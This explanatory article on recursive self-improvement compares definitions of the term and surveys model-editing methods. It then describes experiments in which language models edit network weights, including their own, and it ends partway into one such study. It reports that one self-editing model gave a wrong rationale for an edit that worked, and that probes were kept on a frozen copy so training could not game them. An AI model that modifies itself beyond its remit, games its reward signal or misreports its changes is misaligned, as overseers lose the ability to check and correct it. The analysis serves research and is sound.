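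Zhou and colleagues include agents that rewrite their own code, agents that only reorganise their notes, and SEAL, which fine-tunes itself on text it generates. They also include methods in which a separate "teacher" proposes the changes. If that teacher never changes, the system gets better at its tasks, but the source of its improvements stays the same. Judged by the question in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, this wouldn't be recursive self-improvement. The two surveys appeared within about a month of each other in the autumn of 2026.

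### Attempts to split the term

In November 2025, Simon Lermen argued that people had begun to use "recursive self-improvement" for any automation of AI research, whereas the term originally meant what Yudkowsky described in a 2008 post. Lermen expected that automated research might consist mostly of choosing training data, tuning settings and improving the environments models practise in, much like the work of human researchers.

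Lermen's example is an AI whose working memory is too small for research. In the original sense of recursive self-improvement, the AI notices the problem and enlarges its memory directly. An AI doing research on an opaque neural network might also notice that the network's memory, or its ability to stay on track, is inadequate, but it wouldn't know what to change. It would have to experiment with new training methods, which is slower and may produce a different system. This is the best part of Lermen's argument because it identifies a real difference in what the AI knows.

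Lermen's historical argument is weaker. He also quotes a wiki definition of RSI as improving one's own ability to make self-improvements. This definition doesn't mention editing a running program, and AI-run research could satisfy it if "one's own" includes the successor. In a discussion of the post, one commenter proposed treating recursive self-improvement as a special case of automated AI research. This fits Lermen's expectations quite well, since he thinks automated researchers will probably reach the original kind of RSI eventually, for instance by discovering architectures that are easier to interpret. AI systems might first build trained successors, then an engineered one, and only the engineered one would understand itself well enough to rewrite itself as Yudkowsky described.

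Another commenter suggested keeping the term and adding adjectives. In introspective RSI, an AI observes, understands and modifies its own cognitive processes. In extrospective RSI, AI systems take over the work of human researchers by reading papers, forming hypotheses, writing code, running experiments and analysing the results. The introspective AI improves its own thinking, while the extrospective systems improve the thinking of a different system. The commenter worried that people apply beliefs about introspective RSI to extrospective RSI without checking whether they still hold.

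Under these definitions, self-editing is introspective and a trained successor is extrospective. An engineered successor is harder to classify. It should be extrospective because the designer and the new system are different entities, but the designer would rely on the kind of understanding that the pair associates with introspection. The 27-billion-weight model is also hard to classify, because it studied its own weights with tools, much as an outside researcher would. The commenter expected such cases and predicted that the distinction would become less clear once AI systems trained in interpretability began to apply it to themselves.

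The third pair, "easy" and "hard" RSI, comes from the February 2026 LessWrong post about a hypothetical language model that swaps its MLP blocks for another design. In easy RSI, AIs replace human researchers and develop other, better AIs. In hard RSI, an AI produces a more efficient version of itself with exactly the same memories and goals, by some means other than "just changing numerical values of its weights". The author thought hard RSI might be impossible with neural networks and might need a family of algorithms that nobody has invented.

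Self-editing is neither easy nor hard RSI, although those names suggest that every case is one or the other. A model that finds a faulty part of itself and corrects the weights there has changed only numerical values, and hard RSI requires a new architecture. It isn't easy RSI either, because the model hasn't developed another AI. Hard RSI also requires the AI's memories and goals to stay the same, although an AI could meet either of these requirements without the other.

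One reader objected that recursive self-improvement (RSI) is more of a continuum. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, writes most of the code for its own improvements, which some people consider an early and partial form of RSI. People still take part, so the question is how small their role must become before it fully counts.

This is a good objection to any sharp line between human-led and AI-led research, but it doesn't show that easy RSI gradually turns into hard RSI, because autonomy and understanding can each increase without the other. If a company removed the last human researcher from its training runs, it would have a fully automated way to make trained successors, but the models would be just as opaque as before.

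### What AI companies mean

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor. The rest of the essay makes it unlikely that "designing" refers to an engineered successor, though the word might suggest one. Favaro and Clark describe a progression from people writing all the code, through chatbots and coding agents, to agents that delegate work to other agents. In the last stage, "closing the loop", agents build and train models themselves.

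The work the essay reports is also part of training. In one regular test, Anthropic gives Claude the code that trains a small AI model and asks for a faster version that still passes the same checks. Claude has to understand the training program but not what any weight in the resulting model does. Favaro and Clark expect most progress to come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. None of this work requires the final model to be easier to understand than current ones.

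The essay doesn't always distinguish the successor from the self. Its title refers to AI building "itself", and one passage predicts that Claude will continuously improve future versions of Claude. Both treat the model family as the self. Favaro and Clark are stricter about autonomy. They reserve full recursive self-improvement for a scenario in which AI systems build their successors, separate from one in which AI does most of the development but people still choose research directions and judge the results.

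According to Lermen, OpenAI has made recursive self-improvement its goal and has projected hundreds of thousands of automated AI researchers by 2026 and full AI researchers by 2028. These statements also fit the idea of an AI that engineers its successor, since they describe a research workforce and don't mention a program that edits itself.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) uses the term for AI contributing to its own research and development, which leads to better AI systems that contribute more. According to a footnote, "self" is purely structural and means only that the process refers back to itself. One could equally say "recursive auto-improvement". This avoids the question of whether the new model is the old one.

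Genewein and colleagues define recursive self-improvement (RSI) most narrowly as AI producing better code and designs for the next generation of systems, including architectures, training algorithms and chips. They call this genetic RSI and add two wider kinds. Memetic RSI works through reusable results, such as papers, proofs, software tools and text that later models can learn from. In cooperative RSI, a group of AIs specialises by dividing the work, then reinvests the resources it saves. They illustrate the value of specialisation with Einstein, who they say could not have discovered general relativity if he had had to farm or hunt for his food, even with every earlier scientific text available to him.

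These wider kinds include things that Yudkowsky's narrow term was meant to exclude. He insisted that inventing science doesn't rewrite anyone's neural circuitry, but Genewein and colleagues offer human culture as a model for one kind of RSI. Their reason is that developers can train the next model on the results of earlier ones, so those results end up in its weights, whereas a human parent can't pass on a science education through the genes. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, reached superhuman strength at chess through roughly this kind of training, learning from its own play while its design stayed the same.

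The two companies also disagree about when recursive self-improvement starts. Genewein and colleagues say that weak loops, such as automated architecture search and AI-assisted chip design, are arguably running already. Favaro and Clark use the term for an end point that nobody has reached. The two companies could therefore agree on the facts and still give different answers about whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

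Academic work on AI research agents uses the term in much the same sense. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) observes that AI already makes training and computing more efficient, while the research process behind those gains stays the same. Recursive self-improvement "points the research process at itself", so what improves is the way of doing research rather than a model or its successor.

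### Sorting 1,250 papers

The term also covers much other work. In a July 2026 survey, Chen and colleagues sorted papers from 2024 to 2026 partly by what the system improves. They put 393 papers under behaviour during use, 340 under training, 318 under the evaluator that decides what counts as better, and 139 under the research process itself. The other 60 deal with theory, limits and safety. The research process, which is the companies' main subject, therefore accounts for only about one paper in nine.

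The second axis is who checks the improvement. A person may review each change, or may only audit the results of an automatic check. In a closed loop, the system proposes, checks and applies its changes with no human review. Most of the papers describe systems with an automatic check and a human audit.

Chen and colleagues then separate bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed external evaluator, from open-ended RSI, where the system also changes the criteria or machinery of improvement and no fixed external standard remains. Nearly all the papers study the bounded kind. The definition of open-ended RSI is stricter than Anthropic's definition in one respect. If an AI developed its successor without any human help, but the successor had to pass tests that the AI couldn't change, the process would meet Anthropic's definition, but Chen and colleagues would classify it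 as bounded.

The counts are a rough guide to what researchers publish. One person classified the papers, about one in seven of those added in a second search was off topic, and the survey can only include what companies choose to release. Neither axis records whether a model changed through gradient descent or through an understanding of its parts, so a paper on self-editing and a paper on fine-tuning could be classified the same way.

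### A misuse, or a return to Good?

AI companies usually use "recursive self-improvement" to mean an AI that trains its successor, though they differ somewhat on how much people may still contribute. A company could therefore announce recursive self-improvement by its own definition without having an AI that edits its own internals or one that engineers its successor.

Lermen is right about how Yudkowsky used the phrase in 2008, but the wider meaning isn't a misuse, because Good described the idea more than forty years before that post. Good's machines design other machines. The first is a neural network that people only partly understand, and he doesn't specify how the later ones work. His description fits both trained and engineered successors, and in that respect it is broader than the companies' idea. Self-editing is closer to Yudkowsky's later version, although his AI could read its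 source code, while today's models mostly can't interpret their billions of weights.

Recent usage only partly returns to Good's. His argument begins with a machine that surpasses everyone at everything, whereas the companies expect the process to begin with systems that are skilled at AI research. Genewein and colleagues also apply the term to tools that speed up human researchers a little, which is a much broader use than Good needed to argue for an intelligence explosion.

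The wide meaning does harm when someone applies a conclusion about one process to another. Yudkowsky's expectations about speed, and the hope that an AI could keep its goals while rewriting itself, both depended on the AI understanding its own workings. They may hold for a trained successor too, but that requires a separate argument. Companies and their critics are unlikely to give up the phrase, so the commenter who proposed adjectives had the more practical idea.

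| Who | What improves | Does the same system carry on? | Must the AI understand what it changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Machines, each designed by an earlier one | No, though a selfish machine might enlarge itself instead | Left open |
| Yudkowsky, seed AI | The AI's own source code and architecture | Yes | Yes |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | The AI's own cognitive algorithms | Yes | Not by definition, but he expected little progress without it |
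| Lermen | The algorithm that an AI instance is running on | Yes | Yes |
| Introspective RSI | The AI's own cognitive processes | Yes | Yes |
| Extrospective RSI | AI systems, through ordinary research | No | No |
| Easy RSI | Other AIs, developed by AI researchers | No | No |
| Hard RSI | The AI's design, with its memories and goals intact | Yes | Not stated |
| Yampolskiy, strong RSI | The ability to improve | Not stated | Not stated |
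| Zhou and colleagues | An agent's weights, memory, skills or code | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | The successor that an AI develops with full autonomy | No | No |
| OpenAI, by Lermen's account | AI systems, through automated researchers | No | No |
| Genewein and colleagues | The next AI systems, their data or the way they cooperate | Either | No |
| Chen and colleagues, open-ended RSI | The system and its criteria or machinery of improvement | Either | No |

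## Improving a model by understanding its internals

A model that edited itself could start with techniques that researchers already apply by hand. Researchers find something a model gets wrong, locate the responsible part by intervening on it, change that part, and test what else changed. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang et al.) collects more than 200 papers that follow some version of this cycle, with aims such as safer answers, better reasoning, and more efficient training.

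It is easy to test an edit badly. Suppose a researcher edits a model so that it says the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Researchers often use false facts in these experiments because the model can't have known them already. *SCAN* (2026) lists four things to measure. Reliability is whether the model answers "Rome" to the question used for the edit, and generality is whether it does so when someone rephrases the question. Locality is whether its answers on unrelated topics stay the same. General ability is whether it still does well on broad exams such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects.

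### Adding a direction to the activity

The simplest change leaves the weights alone. While the model runs, a program adds a direction v to the residual stream h at some layer:

h' = h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the model the other way. To find a direction for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), researchers take N questions, each with a sycophantic answer and a frank one. They record the stream for both answers, h⁺ and h⁻, and average the differences:

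v = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ᵢ − h⁻ᵢ)

Both answers respond to the same question, so most of what concerns the topic cancels out, and the rest should mostly represent sycophancy. This method is called contrastive activation addition. It works often enough to be popular, but *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) notes that nobody knows precisely why.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) measured how this kind of steering affects both the targeted behaviour and a model's general abilities. Raj tested four models with 7 to 8 billion weights on seven behaviours, including sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts). For each behaviour, Raj picked the layer where steering had the largest effect, then the strength that had the largest effect at that layer while keeping losses on three general exams within a set limit. Raj then tested both settings,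 unchanged, on new questions. On average, the probability of the targeted answer moved by 12.4 percentage points, almost exactly as much as on the questions used for selection. Random directions of the same length had practically no effect, so the learned direction matters.

The losses in accuracy were harder to predict. With a limit of 3 percentage points on the loss, 40 of 55 settings still worked and stayed within the limit on new data, but with a limit of 1 point, only 9 of 24 did. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that wasn't among the three exams, fell by 10 points on average, although Raj used only 64 problems and most of the individual drops were small enough to be due to chance.

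Multiple-choice results also didn't always carry over to free text. Steering against sycophancy lowered the sycophancy score from 2.29 to 1.35 on a scale from 0 to 4. But the hallucination score rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether Raj added the hallucination direction or subtracted it. Someone who had tested only multiple-choice questions might have adopted this steering to reduce hallucination.

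Steering can also raise test scores. In *COMPASS*, Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026) told models to answer mathematics problems without showing any work. For each attention head, they computed the average difference in activity between problems the model got right and problems it got wrong. They then selected the eight heads where adding this difference would most favour the tokens that tend to begin correct answers. Steering those heads raised accuracy on GSM8K from 66.8% to 83.7% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 76.2% to 89.8% for Qwen3-4B.

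The choice of heads was crucial. An older method steers the heads that best let a simple classifier predict whether the answer will be right. On a harder set of problems, this method cut Llama's accuracy from about 41% to 24%. Many heads contain information about correctness, but few affect the answer usefully.

### Removing a direction from the weights

Steering lasts only as long as a program keeps intervening, and it adds the same vector whatever the input is. A change to the weights is permanent, and its effect can depend on the input. Suppose a matrix W turns an input x into an output Wx, which then joins the residual stream. If r is a direction of length 1, the strength of r in this output is rᵀWx. The edit

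W' = W − r rᵀW

subtracts exactly that much of r from every output. Take a two-dimensional case with

W = [2 1; 1 3], r = (0.6, 0.8)

where the semicolon separates the rows of the matrix. The product rᵀW is (0.6·2 + 0.8·1, 0.6·1 + 0.8·3) = (2, 3). Multiplying r by this row gives the part to subtract:

r rᵀW = [1.2 1.8; 1.6 2.4]

W' = [0.8 −0.8; −0.6 0.6]

For the input (1, 2), the old matrix produces (4, 7), whose strength along r is 0.6·4 + 0.8·7 = 8. The new matrix produces (−0.8, 0.6), whose strength along r is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. The output's strength along (−0.8, 0.6), the direction at right angles to r, stays at 1. The edited matrix writes nothing along r for any input. Other matrices still can, so keeping r out of the stream requires the same edit to every matrix that writes to the stream.

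Complete removal is often too blunt. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, use a family of edits that contains it as a special case:

W' = W + λ r rᵀW / ‖Wᵀr‖

Setting λ = −‖Wᵀr‖, about −3.6 in the example, gives the formula above. Halving this λ removes half of r, and a positive λ strengthens it. Sun and colleagues compute a separate λ for each attention head and neuron based on how closely its average output aligns with the direction, and do not edit those that align weakly. At equal performance on other tasks, their edits did 9.8% better than the best steering method on truthfulness and 12.2% better at shortening the model's reasoning.

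Researchers can also find a direction in the model's weights. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* describes fine-tuning one copy of a model towards a behaviour and another towards its opposite, then subtracting one set of weight changes from the other. Adding this difference to a model's weights, or removing it, often changed behaviour in a wider range of situations than steering the model's activity did. But gradient descent finds this direction, so researchers don't need to know what any of the affected weights do.

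Knowing what activates a feature doesn't always reveal how the network uses it. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, edited an image classifier using features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to split the first one's activity into separate parts. One feature responded to tower shapes, both in churches and in old, column-shaped petrol pumps. Weakening it made the classifier worse at recognising petrol pumps but hardly affected churches, probably because the classifier can also recognise churches by other signs, such as stained glass. It also made the classifier slightly better at recognising chainsaws, apparently because the network had learned to treat a tower as evidence against a chainsaw.

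### Rewriting one stored fact

A more ambitious edit replaces one fact with another. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the classic method, ROME, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first used causal tracing, a variant of activation patching, to look for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, retrieves facts. In a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", they added noise to the tokens for "Space Needle", which usually stopped the model from answering "Seattle". They then restored the normal activity at a single point and measured how much the probability of "Seattle" recovered.

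Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the stream at one middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Most of this recovery seemed to come from the MLP blocks. Meng and colleagues therefore treated the second matrix in an MLP block as a memory, in which a key k (the activity representing the Space Needle) retrieves a value Wk (what the model knows about it).

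To insert a new fact, they average the key k* over 50 short texts that end with the subject's name. They find the new value v* by numerical optimisation, searching for the vector that would make the model give the new answer without changing its idea of what kind of thing the subject is. The edit is then

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Multiplying Ŵ by k* cancels the denominator and gives exactly v*. The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes which keys usually occur, and its inverse reduces the change along directions that many keys share.

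Some interference is still unavoidable, because an edit also changes any fact whose key overlaps with the edited one. If we ignore C and edit the matrix W from before so that the key (1, 0) retrieves (5, 1) instead of (2, 1), the formula gives Ŵ = [5 1; 1 3]. The key (0, 1) still retrieves (1, 3), because it doesn't overlap with the edited key. But the key (1, 1), which does overlap, now retrieves (6, 4) instead of (3, 4).

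In Meng and colleagues' test on 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. This success is weaker evidence than it seems that they had found where the model stores facts, because a researcher can write a new fact into a layer that wasn't the main source of the old one. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reported surprising differences between where causal tracing locates a fact and where editing it works.

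A newer approach tries to find the mechanism in the weights themselves. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) splits weight matrices into simple pieces, each of which reads one direction from its input and writes another to its output. It looks for the pieces that a small language model (85 million weights, excluding its token vectors) uses to complete two common lines of Python code, `import numpy as np` and `import pandas as pd`. Deleting the pieces specific to one library stopped the model from predicting that library's abbreviation and left its other predictions almost unchanged.

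Vigouroux and Sharkey then swapped the directions that two pairs of pieces write. The model now completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np", with little change elsewhere. This is a better test of understanding than deletion, because it required them to predict what a new arrangement would do. They tried the swap only on these two pairs, and they point out that short memorised phrases are easy targets.

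### What a thousand edits do

A model that improves itself would need to make many edits in a row. When edits accumulate, later ones can overwrite earlier ones, and small unwanted changes add up. *KLOD* (2026) cites earlier findings of harm to reasoning and question answering. Early tests often missed these problems because researchers commonly reloaded the original model after every edit, as *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026) explains.

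In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 successive edits to models with about 7 billion weights. Anand tested MEMIT, ROME's successor for editing many facts at once; AlphaEdit, which restricts each change to directions that don't affect the knowledge worth preserving; and two settings of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs little compute.

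In three of five combinations of model and method, MMLU scores fell to chance level. AlphaEdit lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 62.75% to 27.5%, on four-option questions where guessing would score 25%. The edited facts still passed their tests every time, and a locality check showed nothing unusual. AlphaEdit's failure is the most surprising because the method is designed to protect other knowledge. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) explains that this protection is guaranteed only if the protected directions are exactly right. In practice, researchers estimate them from a limited sample, so every edit slightly affects the knowledge it is supposed to leave unchanged.

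The edits that had little or no effect on MMLU scores also did damage. Anand gave the models questions about facts that no edit had touched, together with a correct document, an outdated one and a misleading one. The original Qwen model answered 59.2% of the questions correctly. After 1,000 MEMIT edits it answered 45.4% correctly, although its MMLU score had dropped by only about 2 points. After gentle LoRA training it answered 47.1% correctly, with no drop on MMLU. So this harm isn't limited to methods that locate a fact before editing it.

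MEMIT had changed five matrices. When Anand applied each matrix's change on its own, it had almost no effect on the model's judgement of evidence. The harm came from the combination, so a self-editing model that approved each change separately could miss it.

### Internal features as a training signal

Knowledge of a model's internals can also guide gradient descent instead of replacing it. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire used this approach to reduce hallucinations in Gemma-3-12B-IT, a model with 12 billion weights. They trained probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activity, on labels from a larger model with web search. One probe finds factual claims in the model's text, and another estimates whether each claim is false. If a claim looks false, the program prompts the model to keep, retract or correct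 it. Further probes then score the response, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely.

If the scoring probes read the activity of the model being trained, the model might learn to produce activity that scores well while still getting facts wrong. Prasad and colleagues therefore ran the probes on a frozen copy of the original model, which training couldn't change. The probes still worked on the trained model afterward.

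The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained model making fewer errors to begin with, and 13 came from its repairs. The other 35 came from inserting the repairs into the text as the model wrote it, which made the rest of its answer more careful. Even the untrained model produced roughly 31% fewer hallucinations with the same monitoring and inserted repairs, so much of the gain comes from reading the model's activity while it answers rather than from better weights.

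The side effects were small. The trained model scored within a point of the original on nine of ten standard benchmarks and lost 2 points on MMLU. It also made about as many factual claims as before, so the training hadn't simply taught it to avoid making them. Computing the rewards cost about $3,800 over the first 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having the larger model check every response. The same larger model supplied the training labels and judged the final results, although Prasad and colleagues also checked samples by hand.

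Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes a broader plan to control what a model learns from each example. A model trained on correct mathematics written in the style of a pirate, for instance, gets better at mathematics but also starts to talk like a pirate. Removing the pirate direction from every gradient eventually fails because the model learns another way to represent the style. Blocking one direction can fail like this when training keeps rewarding what was blocked, a problem that a one-time edit to a finished model doesn't have.

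Goodfire claims to have algorithms that avoid this failure, but so far they shape relatively simple behaviours and rewire small circuits. The company also rejects writing networks by hand. Its methods still use gradient descent to find the weights, so they are not self-editing, even if the model being trained supplied the probes.

### Networks designed to be read and edited

Networks are hard to edit largely because nobody designed them to be edited. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) changes the design so that each unit in the MLP blocks combines two feature detectors, A and B, whose values lie between 0 and 1. The unit computes either AB, which is high if both features are present, or A(1 − B), which is high if A's feature is present without B's. If A = 0.9 and B = 0.2, then AB = 0.18 and A(1 − B) = 0.72.

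Detectors are easiest to read if their values v stay close to 0 or 1, so Oskin added a penalty of v(1 − v) to the training loss. This penalty is highest at one half and zero at both ends. But a detector that outputs 0 for every input also has zero penalty, and when the penalty was too strong, the network filled with these useless detectors. Oskin then required each detector's value to vary by some minimum amount across inputs. In the resulting model, 78% of the detectors in the MLP blocks were both decisive and responsive to context, and the model predicted text about as well as a conventional one.

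In the deep layers, edits to these units were 50 to 184 times more local than edits to ordinary neurons. Adding a penalty on units that activate together reduced the number of units representing one concept from 562 to one. The units are still only partly understood, because what a unit responds to is usually much clearer than what it writes to the stream.

A different design gives the model a separate memory, where it looks up stored vectors for short sequences of tokens. *EngramEdit* (2026) edits a fact in such a model by changing only the vectors relevant to that fact. After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96% of its average score on six general tasks. This suggests that some side effects of editing are due to where ordinary networks keep their knowledge, though the result isn't directly comparable with Anand's because the models and tests differ.

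Bilinear MLPs, which Oskin mentions, also grew out of attempts to understand networks. They leave out a step that makes ordinary MLP blocks hard to analyse, so researchers can work out from the weights alone how inputs interact. Like Oskin's own model, they perform about as well as conventional networks. Easier analysis and editing are useful, but these designs haven't made models more capable.

### Correcting behaviour and adding abilities

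Most of these edits correct or redirect something the model could already do. An edit adds an ability, in a useful sense, if the edited model can do something that no reasonable prompt would get from the original. By that standard, the large gains of Dutta and colleagues don't count as a new ability. When they asked the unedited Llama model to reason step by step, it scored 83.4% on GSM8K, almost the same as the steered model's 83.7%.

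In one example, the model had to calculate how much milk 30 sheep give per day if half give 1 kg each and the other half give 2 kg each. When told to answer directly, it answered 15 kg. With steering, it first worked out the two halves separately and got the correct answer, 45 kg. Steering got the model to use an ability it already had. Steered models also generated 20 to 70% fewer tokens than models asked for step-by-step reasoning.

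The name of a steering direction can also overstate what the edit does. *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports modest but consistent gains from steering models towards either "reasoning" or "memorisation". Steering towards memorisation often helped slightly more, so the gains are not evidence that the edits taught the models to reason about idioms.

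The work on hallucinations is a harder case. Prasad and colleagues also asked the original model to grade its own corrections in words. When they used these grades instead of the probes to choose among 256 attempts, repairs succeeded nearly 15 percentage points less often. The model's activity contained information about which corrections were good that the prompt did not extract. Making that information usable is more than a change of style, even though the model already had it.

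ROME does add new facts from outside, but not new abilities. A model that has learned a new location for the Space Needle can use it only with the skills it already has. One of Oskin's edits comes closest to adding a new computation, by making a single unit respond only when two chosen concepts are both present. An ordinary neuron can't do this, but the edit is only a very small step towards, say, a new method of solving equations.

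This pattern arises because a researcher can often correct a behaviour by strengthening or weakening a mechanism that training has already built. If the model has no mechanism for a task, the researcher has to work out an algorithm and the weights to implement it. Apart from edits devised by language models, there is very little evidence that anyone can do this for a broad ability. The largest gain from steering took Gemma4-12B from 49.4% to 88.0% on GSM8K, but the unedited model scored 96.1% when asked to show its work.

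## Language models that edit weights, including their own

In the editing experiments described so far, people chose what to change. A self-editing model would have to choose for itself, and in November 2026 several groups tested whether language models can. According to *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), this work began on 2 November with *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a blog post from MIT's computer science laboratory by Takehi, Teoh, Zhang and Khattab. In weight-space programming, a language model reads and writes a network's weights to pursue a stated goal, without gradient descent.

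### Stopping a small model from repeating itself

Takehi and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with 0.8 billion weights, better at mathematics. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and it often gets stuck repeating itself. Ling and colleagues later found that it failed to finish answering about 90% of questions, even with a limit of about 32,000 tokens. Unfinished answers count as wrong, even if the reasoning is good.

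GPT-6 Astra could analyse the weights in Python, run the small model and try edits on practice questions, but it never saw the test questions. It traced the loops to one direction, which it computed from the small model's activity. It then removed this direction from the output vectors of 64 neurons in layer 15 and 64 in layer 19. Each vector has 1,024 numbers, so the edit changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

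Ling and colleagues confirmed the gain by testing the published edit. The edited model scored 49.5% on MATH-500. On the easier GSM8K problems, it scored 66.9%, compared with 11.8% for the unedited model. They also cite a replication by Kundu that used Claude instead of GPT-6 Astra.

The edit probably removed an obstacle rather than teaching the small model any mathematics, much as steering got Llama to use reasoning it already had. When Ling and colleagues tested many edited versions, almost every newly correct answer was one that the original model had never finished. GPT-6 Astra failed to improve Gemma 3 270M, a small model that rarely repeats itself.

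Koltcov and colleagues point out that Takehi and colleagues didn't compare their edit with random edits of the same size. Ling and colleagues supplied part of that comparison by applying 352 random edits per test, one at a time. The best reached 14.0% on MATH-500 and 22.3% on GSM8K. A simpler edit by GPT-6 Astra, which set 256 columns of one attention matrix to zero, scored about the same, at 13.8% and 22.0%. The edit that removed a direction did far better than any of these. But the random edits couldn't include a direction computed from the model's activity, so nobody knows how well a blind search over such directions would do.

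*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* cites posts by two early critics. Goedecke denies in a title that language models are superhuman at reading and writing weights, and Honnibal calls the report about Qwen misleading. A human researcher could probably have found the same edit, since researchers were already removing directions from weights in 2024 and anyone who reads a few of the small model's answers will notice the loops. But an AI doesn't need to be superhuman at this to improve itself, and it matters more whether it can keep finding useful edits without a person's help.

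### A small model that edits itself

GPT-6 Astra is far more capable than the model it edited. Ling and colleagues took away the stronger model and let Qwen3.5-0.8B edit its own weights in a loop:

1. The model sees a catalogue of 318 tensors (blocks of its weights), its scores on practice questions, and the ends of a few of its answers next to the correct ones.
2. It picks one or two tensors. A program then shows it statistics such as their mean, and up to 64 of the actual numbers.
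3. It proposes one or two edits and gives a reason. An edit can set a block of weights to zero, for instance, or multiply it by a number.
4. The program applies the proposal to a copy of the weights, and the copy answers two batches of practice questions.
5. If the copy gets enough extra answers right, and does no worse on either batch, it replaces the current model. From then on, it answers the questions and also proposes the next edit.

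The small model had much less to work with than GPT-6 Astra, since it couldn't run any analysis of its own.

Ling and colleagues tried two versions of the loop. One listed the tensors in random order and kept any proposal that produced at least one more correct answer on 64 questions. The other listed them by layer and required at least three more correct answers on 256 questions. They ran each version at least 24 times per test and compared the results on a separate set of questions. They then ran the full GSM8K and MATH-500 tests on only the best three runs of each group.

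The version with the ordered list did best. Its top scores were 61.0% on GSM8K, up from 11.8%, and 24.7% on MATH-500, up from 7.0%. When Ling and colleagues took the best models from the random-order version and continued with the ordered list, the top scores rose to 62.2% and 32.2%. Some edits were tiny, such as one that changed only 16 numbers in the original model and produced a model that scored 24.2% on MATH-500.

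To find out what an ordinary run achieves, Ling and colleagues also picked six runs per test in advance and tested them regardless of how they turned out. These runs still gained a lot, averaging 24.7 points on GSM8K and 7.7 on MATH-500. But few runs were close to the average on GSM8K, because the gain depended on whether a run found a powerful edit. Of the 24 runs with the ordered list, eleven gained more than 23 points on the comparison questions and thirteen gained less than 10.

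### Good edits for bad reasons

The proposal behind the 61.0% model illustrates why Ling and colleagues doubt that the model understood its edits. The model chose the first two tensors of the first layer. One of them, A_log, holds 16 numbers that set how quickly the layer forgets earlier text, and their mean was −1.979. The model multiplied 16 numbers in the other tensor by −1.979 and added −1.979 to each number in A_log. It explained that the weights had been multiplied by about that number by mistake and that the edit would undo this, but undoing it would have required dividing by the number, not multiplying by it again.

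The edit still raised the number of correct answers on two batches of 128 practice questions, from 12 to 78 and from 20 to 87. A_log stores the logarithm of the forgetting rate, so adding −1.979 cuts the rate to about 14% of what it was (e^−1.979). Changing how fast the first layer forgets is a reasonable thing to try in a model that repeats itself, but the model seems to have tried it because those tensors were at the top of the list.

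Its other proposals support this. When the list was ordered, 62% of its valid edits were in the first layer, compared with 2.9% when the order was random. All 15 models that Ling and colleagues selected from the ordered version had an edit to A_log in the first layer, and none of the nine from the random-order version did. Depending on the setting, 9% to 28% of the values the language model wrote were copies of a statistic it had just read. One explanation consisted entirely of the sentence "The cost of one chair is $11," which the model had copied from its answer to a practice question.

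Of 11,580 proposals, the program rejected 69% before testing them, mostly because they repeated an earlier edit or rescaled a whole tensor, which the instructions forbade. It kept 12% of the rest, but many of those edits helped only by chance. In the random-order version, more than 40% of the rounds that kept an edit made the model worse on the comparison questions.

To test whether the model was just guessing, Ling and colleagues replaced its proposals with random ones and left the rest of the loop unchanged. With the same number of edits, the best result on GSM8K was 32.8% for random search and 31.9% for self-editing. On MATH-500, random search found no improvement, while self-editing reached 17.3%. Random search needed about 70% more edits to reach 13.6%. The model's proposals were therefore somewhat better than random ones on MATH-500 and no better on GSM8K.

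Ling and colleagues ran this comparison with random search only on the random-order version, not on the ordered list that produced all the highest scores. The order of that list led the model to the first layer, so a random search that favoured the first few entries might have found the same edits. Until someone tests this, the jump to 62.2% is weak evidence that the model contributed more than random guessing would.

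Ling and colleagues conclude that the method is best seen as a search in which the model proposes edits. The program has the correct answers to the practice questions, decides which edits to keep and undoes harmful ones. This search can succeed even if good edits are rare, because the program tests every proposal and needs only one that helps. Of the 352 single random edits on GSM8K, 78 lowered the score by more than its usual fluctuation and 24 raised it by more than that. Noise alone would produce roughly 18 such increases, so perhaps only a handful really helped.

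### A 27-billion-weight model and its frozen copy

Fan and colleagues gave a larger model much better tools. Qwen3.5-27B could write its own code to analyse and change the weights, and record its internal activity. It could also run itself up to 20 times per session, for example to compare edited and unedited weights on the same problems. The editor was a frozen copy with the original weights. A program tested each edit on reserved practice problems, and the model then decided whether to submit or withdraw it.

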